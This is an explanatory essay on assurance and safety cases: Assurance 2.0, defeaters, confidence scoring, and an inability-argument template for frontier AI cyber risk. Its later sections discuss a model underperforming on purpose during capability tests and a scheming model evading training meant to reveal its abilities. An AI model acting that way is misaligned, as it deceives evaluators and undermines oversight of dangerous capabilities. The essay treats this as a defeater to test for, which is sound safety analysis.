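Assurance 2.0 allows unsupported assumptions, though the testing example might suggest otherwise. In the 2024 paper, which they revised in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case's author can give the side-claim its own argument, make it the top claim of a separate case, or leave it "unsupported as an explicit assumption". Anyone may then challenge that assumption. Their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), also allows a finished argument to rest on assumptions.

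Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, add that the author must specially mark an assumption and justify it. The justification can be weaker than evidence and may only be a paragraph explaining why the author thinks it reasonable to rely on the claim. This is still more than GSN requires.

The most consistent reading of the documents is that an author should support a side-claim where possible, and otherwise has to label it as an assumption and justify it. The documents don't show a simple change from a strict rule to a lenient one. The manifesto already says that people sometimes call a side-claim an "assumption", and its demand for evidence concerns one example. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) says that side-claims about the conditions for a substitution "must be justified by their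 own arguments and evidence". That wording appears in the edition of May 2024, the same month as the report on defeaters that permits assumptions.

Clarissa/ASCE, the software for the method, treats an ordinary claim with nothing beneath it as unsupported, and so treats the top claim as unsupported too. Once the author marks the claim as an assumption, the program treats it as true without assessing the justification. An author could therefore assume that "these are the only threats to sound testing", justify this poorly, and the program would still treat the argument as complete.

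The program also treats each reasoning step as sound unless someone attaches an objection. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a checkbox for reviewers, because an objection can record what is wrong. But the diagram then looks the same whether a reviewer read everything and agreed or read nothing.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the side-claim "something missing here" as a placeholder in unfinished work. It makes the step deductive in form, but no evidence supports it, so the gap stays visible. This should help early in a project, when nobody yet knows the details of the design. The author still has to realise that something is missing.

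### Defeaters

The manifesto distinguishes two main ways to defeat a claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence is inadequate, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim. For example, a critic could undercut the claim that a test oracle is sound by pointing out that the engineers checked it only against old software, or rebut it by showing that the oracle accepted a wrong answer.

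Bloomfield and colleagues show how a defeater can expose a bad side-claim. An electrician has installed a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. The argument relies on a side-claim, with its own supporting argument, that there are no other cases to consider. A reviewer objects that each part might work now but soon fail. The bulb is a long-life LED, which answers the objection for the bulb. Nobody has shown that the switch or the wiring will last, so the side-claim becomes unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is OK.

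The problem was that the author had taken "OK" to mean "works now". The repair is to define "OK" as working now and for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The side-claim had already passed one check, so supporting a side-claim doesn't guarantee that it is true. It was still useful because it gave the reviewer a specific sentence to challenge.

Under GSN's rules, experts judge how much of the argument a successful challenge affects. In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved or confirmed objection leaves the affected claim and everything that depends on it unsupported. A refuted objection has no effect, but the author can keep it as a record. If an objection is confirmed, the author must change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt. These rules make it harder for someone who expects the system to be safe to ignore an awkward objection, although people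 still have to judge whether the objection is relevant and whether it has been refuted.

Someone also has to think of each defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. That team would need only one strong objection to succeed, whereas the original authors have to answer every one.

### Weighing the evidence

Evidence can be consistent with a claim without telling us much about whether it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One way to express this is a measure from Kemeny and Oppenheim:

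(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability if the claim is false. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near zero means the evidence barely distinguishes the two possibilities, and a negative value means the evidence counts against the claim.

Suppose engineers check a test oracle by giving it outputs they already know to be right or wrong. On a difficult set, a sound oracle has a 90% chance of passing and an unsound one a 10% chance. The measure is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. On an easy set, the chances are 90% and 80%, so the measure is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06.

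A reviewer who asks only how probable the claim is after the test could miss this difference. If the reviewer already thought the oracle was 95% likely to be sound, a pass on the easy set would raise this to about 95.5%. Nearly all of that final figure comes from the reviewer's earlier opinion. Someone who already believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have been impressed by weak evidence in the same way.

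In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers have extensively validated the oracle against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed "a little". An oracle that is wrong about the new requirements could have done just as well on the old version. If the chance of good results was 90% whether the oracle is right or wrong about the new requirements, the measure is 0 / 1.8, or zero. They conclude that the evidence has no value.

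Zero seems too low if an unsound oracle might also be wrong about the requirements that stayed the same, because the old validation would probably have caught that. Suppose half of unsound oracles have this fault and only 10% of those would pass the validation, while 90% of the other half would pass. An unsound oracle then passes 50% of the time, and the measure is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29. Bloomfield and Rushby say their conclusion holds only without further evidence about the oracle and the requirements. They also recommend informal judgments such as "low" or "high" over numbers in most cases. The exercise is useful because it makes someone ask what has changed since the validation.

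Bloomfield and Rushby later split the use of evidence into two claims, one about the measurement and one about what follows from it. Their example is American military aircraft in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures left out aircraft that had been shot down. Aircraft with heavy engine damage tended not to return, so the engine needed the armour. The counts were correct, but the conclusion relied on an unstated, false premise that the returning aircraft were typical. Writing the two claims separately prompts the author to explain how one leads to the other, which makes such a premise easier to notice.

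The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure can't help with an assumption that has no evidence. It also rates the evidence for only one claim at a time. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to score a whole argument.

### When the author may stop

Bloomfield and Rushby take their standard for a finished case, indefeasibility, from the theory of knowledge. A case is indefeasible if its justification is so strong that no credible new information would change the decision. Doubts can remain if people have examined and knowingly accepted them. For example, engineers may design a system to survive one failed sensor because past experience suggests that this is enough, while accepting that two could fail.

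For each residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby require the author to consider the chance that accepting it was a mistake, together with the worst that could then happen. They sort the resulting risks into four levels:

- A significant risk is above the threshold for concern, so the author must remove or reduce it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold, but many such risks together could exceed it.
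- Manageable risks are a group of minor risks whose number and total severity stay below the threshold.
- Negligible risks are trivial even when there are many of the same kind.

Static analysis, in which a tool checks code without running it, provides an example of a minor risk. The tool may leave some questions for people to decide, and Bloomfield and Rushby say ten such questions might be acceptable but a hundred would not. If a reviewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a serious fault on each question, the chance of missing at least one is about 1% for ten questions and almost 10% for a hundred.

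Indefeasibility is hard to apply to doubts nobody has thought of. The manifesto says that a case is no longer indefeasible when there "may be doubts that we do not know about". Read literally, this would disqualify every case, since there may always be such doubts. In the later papers, the standard is confidence that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this judgment may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect.

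The standard therefore depends on people's confidence, and the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case were confident too. A record of objections gives an outsider something better to check. If the record for an aircraft that refuels in flight didn't mention escaping fuel, the outsider would have good reason to doubt that anyone had searched properly for objections.

### Why Rushby wants deductive steps

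Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) gives the fullest defence of deductive steps. When a step's subclaims only suggest its conclusion, he argues, some missing premise *a* would make them guarantee it. If nobody can imagine such a premise, the step is a fallacy. An author who knows anything about *a* ought to add it to the argument, and otherwise can't estimate how much doubt its omission leaves.

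The last point goes too far, because people can sometimes estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is, for example by comparing hazard lists that two teams made separately. Rushby could reply that such an estimate is evidence for a claim that the list is complete, which is where he wants the uncertainty to be placed.

Rushby's practical reasons are stronger. A reviewer can test a deductive step by asking whether all the subclaims could be true and the parent claim false. There is no agreed test for whether an inductive step is strong enough, so authors are tempted to add reassuring material "just in case". Rushby thinks the 2011 proposal to separate safety and confidence arguments makes this material easier to read but gives no way to assess what the material contributes. Reviewers can also check deductive steps one at a time. If a step has an admitted gap, they have to check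 whether another part of the argument makes up for it.

One of the two objections Rushby expects is that deductive steps will be very hard to write. He replies that this may reflect how hard it is to show that a system is safe, in which case an easier argument only hides the difficulty.

The other objection comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encloses part of it or somebody is hammering one end flat. Nobody can list every exception, so perhaps every step about the real world is inductive. Rushby replies that calling the step inductive gives the reviewer nothing to act on. With a deductive step, the author lists the conditions and says "this is where we make our stand". Rushby admits that this is philosophical hubris, but thinks it leads to better reviews.

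### Does a side-claim only move the doubt?

An author can make any step deductive by adding the side-claim "If these subclaims are true, so is the parent claim". This adds no information, and all the original doubt now applies to the side-claim.

Graydon makes a similar point about hazards in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015). Most safety arguments have two premises, that engineers identified hazards adequately and that they manage every identified hazard acceptably, and conclude that they manage all hazards acceptably. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument deductive, but Graydon says this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

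In their own example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim about hazards with evidence that engineers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This evidence is close to the premise that Graydon started with, and it doesn't guarantee that the list of hazards is complete. If there is a 20% chance that the engineers missed a hazard, adding the side-claim doesn't reduce that chance.

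Rushby would accept most of this, because he wants the uncertainty to be in the steps that connect evidence to claims. The disagreement is about whether moving it there helps. It probably does when the side-claim is specific. A reviewer who reads "The oracle, the procedure and the software version are the only threats to sound testing" is more likely to think of another threat than one who reads only that the subclaims suffice. But readers who see a logically valid argument may worry less about its premises.

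Rushby considers the related objection that subclaims strong enough to guarantee a conclusion may have only weak evidence. He says if the engineers can't write a better argument, they should change the design. A simpler design may well have fewer interactions to analyse, but no redesign lets them prove that their list of hazards is complete.

Graydon also doubts that formal arguments are worthwhile. "Formal" can mean that an argument follows fixed rules of structure, uses logical symbols instead of ordinary language, or is deductive. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed formal arguments. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. One researcher chose the papers and looked at only the first 60 results when a search returned many, so the survey is weak evidence of how common each proposal was, but the lack of good evidence in all 20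 papers still matters.

The drawback that worries him most is that fewer people will be able to read the argument. Managers, operators and maintenance engineers all need to know what the designers assumed about how people would use the system. This worry applies less to Assurance 2.0 than to arguments in symbols, because its claims are in ordinary language, but readers still have to learn about its blocks, side-claims and defeaters.

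The survey came five years before the manifesto and doesn't directly cover Assurance 2.0, but the lack of evidence remains a problem. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, and planned an evaluation that might follow Graydon's ideas. In the revised 2024 paper, they still say that the best way to find and manage defeaters needs further evaluation. Neither paper measures whether reviewers who use the method find more false premises.

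### Machine-learning systems

The manifesto presents Assurance 2.0 partly as a response to machine learning, saying that existing assurance cases were "floundering" when people applied them to autonomous systems. The later papers are more cautious. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its design handles them. They mainly have traditional systems in mind, such as flight controls and nuclear power plants, and leave AI to other papers.

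Side-claims show why this understanding matters. Rushby describes an argument that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The argument needs a side-claim that there are no other modes, which engineers can check against the design. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers have no such list of modes to check. A claim that it behaves differently only in certain known conditions has to rest mostly on tests, which may omit another condition that changes its behaviour.

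Bloomfield and Rushby say that finding reasons to trust a finished system "may be infeasible" if it uses AI or machine learning, because it lacks the structure and design that could provide them. They suggest instead putting the AI component in a larger system whose safety depends very little on that component. For instance, a neural network could steer a warehouse vehicle while a simple separate circuit stops the vehicle whenever something comes too close. The safety argument would then depend mainly on the circuit, and on a side-claim that it prevents every kind of collision that matters. This is harder for a general-purpose AI model that writes text or code, since no simple circuit can recognise all the harmful things the model might write.

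Other researchers have nonetheless applied the method to frontier AI, including in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds "contextual doubt" to Bloomfield and Rushby's kinds of residual doubt. It covers factors outside the developer's control and assumptions about the environment in which people will use the model. One suggested response is to keep monitoring the safety case after release, when the developer can compare those assumptions with what users do.

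## Do confidence scores reveal a bad premise?

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed many ways to quantify confidence in a whole safety argument. An analyst scores each item at the bottom of the argument, for example 95% for a test report, and a formula combines the scores into one for the top claim. A doubtful premise should then lower the final score, and reviewers could trace the drop to its source. How far the score drops depends heavily on the formula.

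### Twenty premises at 99%

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 premises all being true, and an expert is 99% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the expert should be about 82% confident (0.99²⁰) that all of them are true. If they aren't independent, that figure could be as low as 80%, because the chance that at least one is false reaches its maximum of 20 × 1%, or 20%, when no two can be false together.

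Now suppose that one of the 20 is "All hazards have been identified", that nobody has supported it, and that a more careful expert would give it only 60%.

| How the analyst combines the scores | All 20 at 99% | One at 60% | The 60% premise treated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | 80% | 41% | 81% |
| Product, for independent premises | 82% | 50% | 83% |
| Average | 99% | 97% | 99% |

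Treating the weak premise as certain hides its 40% share of the doubt. The argument then appears slightly stronger than it did with every premise at 99%. This happens whenever a formula leaves out assumptions or context.

Averaging the scores nearly hides a weak premise, even when the analyst honestly scores it at 60%. The average for the 20 premises is 97%, which is far too high as the chance that all of them are true. That chance can't be higher than 60%, the chance that the weakest premise is true.

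### The NASA study

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 scoring techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how the probabilities of linked statements depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, recording uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. The last used a weighted average.

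They first tried to reproduce each paper's worked example, then altered it in a way that should change confidence and checked whether the score responded sensibly. Where they could, they kept the original weights and formulas so that their own choices wouldn't explain the results. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

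One failure concerned the completeness of a hazard list. Zhao and colleagues had scored an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, their technique gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gave 90.0%. The results are linear, so going from no trust in the list to complete trust adds just 3.6 points. Somebody who is almost sure that the list is incomplete has little reason to be 86% confident that the system is safe, even though a system can be safe when its hazard list is incomplete.

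A technique by Ayoub and colleagues, which scores how sufficient the evidence is, also failed. Graydon and Holloway expanded its example from two hazards to 21, and the argument scored 0.801. They then imagined that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so the proof didn't show what it was meant to. When they cut that proof's score from 0.8 to 0.05, the overall score fell only to 0.765, because the technique averages over the hazards. In another version, operating history showed one hazard occurring far more often than its limit allowed, and the argument still scored 0.777.

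They also merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the evidence, and reported that the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. This appears to be an arithmetic mistake, because 0.079 is the total score of the three remaining hazards divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. So the score depends on how analysts happen to group the hazards, but much less than they reported. The other two failures don't rely on this figure.

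Techniques that multiply scores had the opposite problem. With Cyra and Górski's technique, an analyst could be certain about four hazards, have very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three, and end up with "very low confidence" in the system. An argument with almost no evidence about one hazard got the same rating, so the score couldn't distinguish ordinary doubts about many hazards from a serious gap in the evidence about one.

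Some techniques handled context badly. Duan and colleagues scored an argument about an airport X-ray machine. One context element in the argument states that engineers have identified all causes of excess radiation, but the calculation left context out, so doubts about that statement couldn't affect the result. Guiochet and colleagues scored context as if it were a premise, but a context element such as "Control System Definition" is neither true nor false. Another technique rated hazard logs partly by asking whether there was information on the competence of the staff, so a record showing that the staff were incompetent would count as a yes.

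These examples show that the techniques can go badly wrong, but not how often they do. Graydon and Holloway argue that showing such cases are rare would take studies of typical analysts scoring typical arguments, and only two of the techniques had any empirical support. One had a trial with 31 master's students, and the other had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Neither study tested whether unsafe systems got lower scores.

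### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby think most of these failures arose because the techniques didn't check an argument's logic separately, and so produced scores for unsound arguments. The argument about 21 hazards holds only if every hazard is under control. Once a reviewer knows that the proof for one hazard is worthless, the conclusion no longer follows, whatever the average is. In Assurance 2.0, the reviewers would have the argument repaired before anyone calculated a score.

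This explanation is convincing for the examples in the NASA study, where the analyst already knows which premise is bad. If nobody had noticed the mistake in the theorem prover, the proof would have kept its score of 0.8 and no formula would have revealed the problem. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case would presumably have given a high score to their false statement about the hot-air duct.

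Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, published in December 2025, uses different formulas for different kinds of step:

- If two kinds of evidence address the same claim independently, the analyst multiplies the doubts. Testing at 95% and static analysis at 90% leave a doubt of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.
- If the subclaims cover separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards, the analyst takes an average weighted by risk.
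- If each subclaim depends on the ones before it, the analyst multiplies the confidences. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contains a claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new type of attack (48%), revise the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%), which gives about 22%.

The analyst then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, so doubt about the hazard list lowers the final figure. In Zhao and colleagues' example, 90% confidence about the two hazards and 85% confidence in the list give 76.5%. With 0.1% confidence in the list, the result is 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the NASA figure as 0.01% and get 0.009%.) A result that low is best read as a sign that the argument proves very little, because the system might still be safe.

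Assessors or other experts estimate scores for assumptions too. In one example, the assumption that a test oracle is correct gets 92% despite having no evidence. Averaging this with 97% and 99% for two other premises gives 96%, but if the conclusion needs all three premises, confidence in them together can't exceed 92%. Bloomfield and Rushby say the numbers are "plucked from the air" and a Bayesian network would suit this step better because the premises depend on one another.

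A confidence score can leave out residual doubts. The analyst may assign a doubt a number, or may ignore it because reviewers have already judged it negligible. Ignoring it has the same effect as assigning a premise 100% confidence, so if the reviewers were wrong, the score won't reflect their error.

The method can also hide a weak premise that passes the logical check. Suppose reviewers accept all 21 claims about hazards as true, but their confidence in one is 70% instead of 95%. With equal weights, average confidence falls by only 1.2 points. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their main formulas aren't very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They suggest multiplying the confidences or adding the doubts as an extra check. Reviewers could also look for the lowest score.

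### Scoring assumptions in GSN

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to GSN diagrams. Each score, or "opinion", has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, belief is usually *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The uncertainty score distinguishes a claim with no evidence, which has an uncertainty of 1, from a claim with strong evidence on both sides, even though a single probability could be 50% for both.

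The analyst gives each assumption, such as A1, its own opinion. The analyst can then keep A1 as a condition, so that the score applies to the goal "given A1" and the condition carries through to the top of the argument. Alternatively, the analyst can combine the opinion about A1 with opinions about how likely the goal is if A1 is true and if it is false.

In the paper's example, if A1 holds, the top goal has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. The main results table lists the same figures without the condition, which amounts to treating A1 as certain. Herd and colleagues then vary the opinion about A1 and show that confidence in the goal falls as confidence in A1 does. If half of the uncertainty counts as belief, the goal is about 85% likely given A1. If A1 is only 65% likely and the goal fails whenever A1 does, the goal's probability drops to about 55%.

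Stating the condition with the score is more transparent than silently assuming it, but this works only if people repeat the condition whenever they quote the score. A manager could easily shorten "85%, given that all hazards have been identified" to "85%".

Herd and colleagues score only goals, evidence and assumptions, because these can be true or false, and don't work out rules for ordinary context elements. The statement "System has no common mode failures" would therefore affect the score as an assumption but not as a context element. Graydon's rule that context may only define terms would keep such a statement out of context elements.

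The effect of an unsupported goal also depends on how the analyst reads the diagram. One goal in the example has no evidence, so its uncertainty is 1. The analyst treats it as extra support for a claim that another goal already supports, so it has no effect on the result. If the analyst instead read the claim as needing both goals, the missing evidence would cut their combined belief from 0.95 to about 0.32, even in the scenario with perfect evidence everywhere else.

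Several of the formulas assume that items of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues say this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. The analyst must also supply two conditional opinions for every link. Herd and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only on a small example.

### An alternative without numbers

Three of the researchers whose techniques Graydon and Holloway criticised had helped them reproduce the calculations. Other researchers later tried to answer the criticism with better formulas. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) cites such attempts by Wang and colleagues (2019) and Nešić and colleagues (2021). Hafver's team avoids numbers and labels each claim true, false or uncertain. If a claim necessary for the conclusion is uncertain, the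 conclusion is uncertain too, however strong the rest of the argument is.

They let an author assume a claim only if somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. If the claim is outside the author's control, it must be reasonable to require somebody else to control it. In their example, a machine-learning tool looks for cracks in photographs. They are willing to assume that the photographs cover all the areas an inspector would examine, because people can check this, but not that experts find as many cracks in photographs as on site. The claim that the tool matches an expert therefore stays uncertain.

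This test is much stricter than GSN's definition of an assumption. "All hazards have been identified" would probably fail it, since a missed hazard may stay unnoticed until it causes an accident. But nearly every real argument might also come out as uncertain. Hafver and colleagues would accept this as a reason to keep improving the argument, but they haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

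Hafver and colleagues also mention a formula for their rule, which counts a claim as 50% likely when the justification for a step fails. They advise against using it, because a number can suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge supports. For the hazard list with 0.1% confidence, the formula gives 50%, compared with 86.4% from Zhao and colleagues' technique and 0.09% from Bloomfield and Rushby's. The spread of these results supports the warning.

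### What practitioners use

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail, and who averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had used some form of review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system, although another 13 knew about such methods. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but the gap between the use of review and the use of quantitative methods is very wide.

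Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and one had a positive opinion. Some didn't trust the results, and some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others doubted that people could choose sensible inputs or defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Quantitative methods can also take considerable work. Diemert and colleagues describe one that needs at least three numbers for each node, so an industrial argument with 500 nodes would need at least 1,500.

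Interviewees were more positive about looking for objections, though they found it hard to know when to stop. One described a company that had written a safety case for each release of its product and then, for the first time, went through the argument looking for reasons to doubt it. The company found about 25 problems that it had missed, and around 12 of them were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and nobody scored the same safety cases for comparison. But a scoring formula can only combine doubts that somebody has already entered, and the company hadn't known about these problems.

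## The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The simplest argument for releasing an AI model is that it couldn't cause serious harm even if its developer removed every safeguard. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. A control argument is that safeguards will stop a capable model from causing harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could do harm.

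Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They wrote that developers already relied largely on this kind of reasoning, often without stating it. Their template is an early design for a hypothetical model. They called it a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could be false.

### From cyber risk down to a test score

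The template is in CAE, which Goemans and colleagues chose because they thought newcomers would find it easier than GSN. They put definitions in a separate table and show many of the linking premises as side-claims. The main line of the argument has five levels:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not significantly help anyone carry out conventional cyberattacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones.
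3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years' professional experience.
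4. The model can't help the attacker reach the apprentice's level on two sets of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
5. When testers ran the model on these tasks, it scored no higher than an apprentice would.

Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument about novel attacks relies on the developer's promise to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This argument depends on how well the developer would react. It can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw the copies.

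### Which premises have support

The argument about conventional attacks depends mainly on four premises. The model is hypothetical, so "support" here means the kind of evidence a real developer would have to supply.

| Premise | Support in the template | What the template still assumes or defines |
|---|---|---|
| The risk scenarios are complete. | Outside experts' risk models, or an outside review of the developer's own | Conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack (assumed). |
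| The test tasks stand in for real attacks. | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert judgment | The choice of tasks and the pass mark are all that matter (assumed). |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability. | Records of the testers' methods, audits, and extra training on the tasks | Testers need only match what the attacker could foreseeably do (defined). |
| The model did not underperform on purpose. | Extra training on the tasks | Too little effort by testers and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score (assumed). |

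Goemans and colleagues openly label all three assumptions but defend only the first, which they say is logically true because conventional and novel attacks are opposites.

Their own definitions don't support this. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while a novel one uses speculative AI capabilities for "currently unknown methods of attack". Suppose researchers publish a new technique that no criminal has used yet. It is well understood but not currently observed, so it isn't conventional, and its method is known, so it isn't novel either. The developer might not test for it or watch for it. The insulin pump argument had the same kind of gap between "commanded" and uncommanded doses. Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional would close the gap between the two types of attack.

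The last assumption in the table has a similar problem. Suppose somebody invents a much better way of running the model after its release, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The test score would then understate what the model can do, even though the testers did everything the definition requires and the model held nothing back.

Other premises are easier to miss. Goemans and colleagues define "uplift" as raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled one. By this definition, a model that lets an apprentice attack 50 companies a week instead of one provides no uplift, though it could do a great deal of damage. They acknowledge this and ask for research on how AI could make attacks larger or more frequent. In a footnote to an example about cyber risk, they also presume that individually acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable total, a weakness the insulin pump argument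 shared.

They also advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, arguing that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This reasoning works better for people than for AI models, whose abilities can be surprisingly uneven. A model might fail at a routine step in a simple attack and still be very good at finding an obscure flaw in a program.

### What happened when researchers applied Assurance 2.0

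*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, applies Assurance 2.0 to the part of the template about novel attacks rather than the part about test results. Its example is the one-week shutdown claim, which allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown, with a side-claim that no time is lost between these stages. An analyst who multiplies the confidence in each of the three stages gets about 22% for the whole claim.

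With 80% confidence in the side-claim, overall confidence falls from 22% to 17%. Detection was the weakest stage because attackers have often gone unnoticed for weeks, and answering that objection would raise overall confidence to 25%. Answering the objection that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. These figures are illustrative. They show how a developer could decide which doubt to investigate first, but they don't measure how likely a real developer is to react in time.

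The calculation also showed that the method requires very high scores. The fragment has only seven elements to score, but each would need about 99.3% for the claim to reach 95%. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 50 such elements would need about 99.9% for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for predictions about attackers and company executives.

They found a deeper problem with monitoring. The developer monitors for novel attacks because it can't foresee them. If doubt remains about the monitoring, under Assurance 2.0 the developer must assess the resulting risk, but this means estimating the harm from attacks it can't foresee. They suggest that developers might do better to argue that society could withstand and recover from an unexpected attack, although that argument would need its own evidence.

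Another step in their example infers that an attack using AI won't cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, because no earlier novel attack did. This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, but here the step needs a side-claim explaining why past attacks are a good guide, which a reviewer can dispute. Barrett and colleagues don't present the fragment as a strong argument.

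They also estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies made estimates, saw a summary of one another's answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven defeaters and 19% for the eighth, which was that a scheming model could get around the extra training meant to reveal its abilities.

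If these estimates were right, the chance that none of the defeaters holds would be at most 27%, and far lower if they were independent. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of them in a finished safety case. They also point out that repeated runs gave similar answers. That makes the method reproducible, but copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 general forecasting questions, but probably few of those resembled the question of whether a model would hide its abilities.

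Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers use techniques like Assurance 2.0 as models become more capable, that somebody write standard guidelines for assessing confidence, and that outsiders search the safety case for flaws. They would use the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument. The recommendation about outsiders is most clearly linked to the template's weak points, since Goemans and colleagues themselves list the risk that testers under commercial pressure will choose tasks on which the model does badly.

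### The full-ability premise as a side-claim

A low test score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the testers drew out everything the model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. Goemans and colleagues include a side-claim that testing drew out the model's capabilities to the fullest extent the risk scenario requires. A developer could easily read this as a claim about how hard the testers worked, and support it with records of their work.

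A stricter version would be about the model: "No method available to a technical non-expert while the model is in use would bring that person up to the apprentice's score." The step then has the form Assurance 2.0 asks for. If this side-claim and the test result are both true, the model can't raise such a person to the apprentice's level on these tasks. The stricter wording also makes it easier to think of defeaters:

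- Another way of running the model might give a higher score. Testers can answer this by trying several, including the best ones that the developer and its customers use.
- An attacker might make more attempts. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will usually fail a single test, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.
- An attacker might train the model on better examples than the testers had. Goemans and colleagues mainly worry about governments with private collections of software flaws, but a technical non-expert could use a version that somebody else had trained and shared.
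- Somebody might publish a better method after the model's release. The developer can watch for this and repeat the tests, provided it can still withdraw the model.
- The model might have underperformed on purpose.

Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough that some later improvement wouldn't make the model dangerous. This is sensible, but the developer has to decide how large a margin to leave, and recent results suggest it may have to be very large.

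### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Only the software around the model differed between the two setups.

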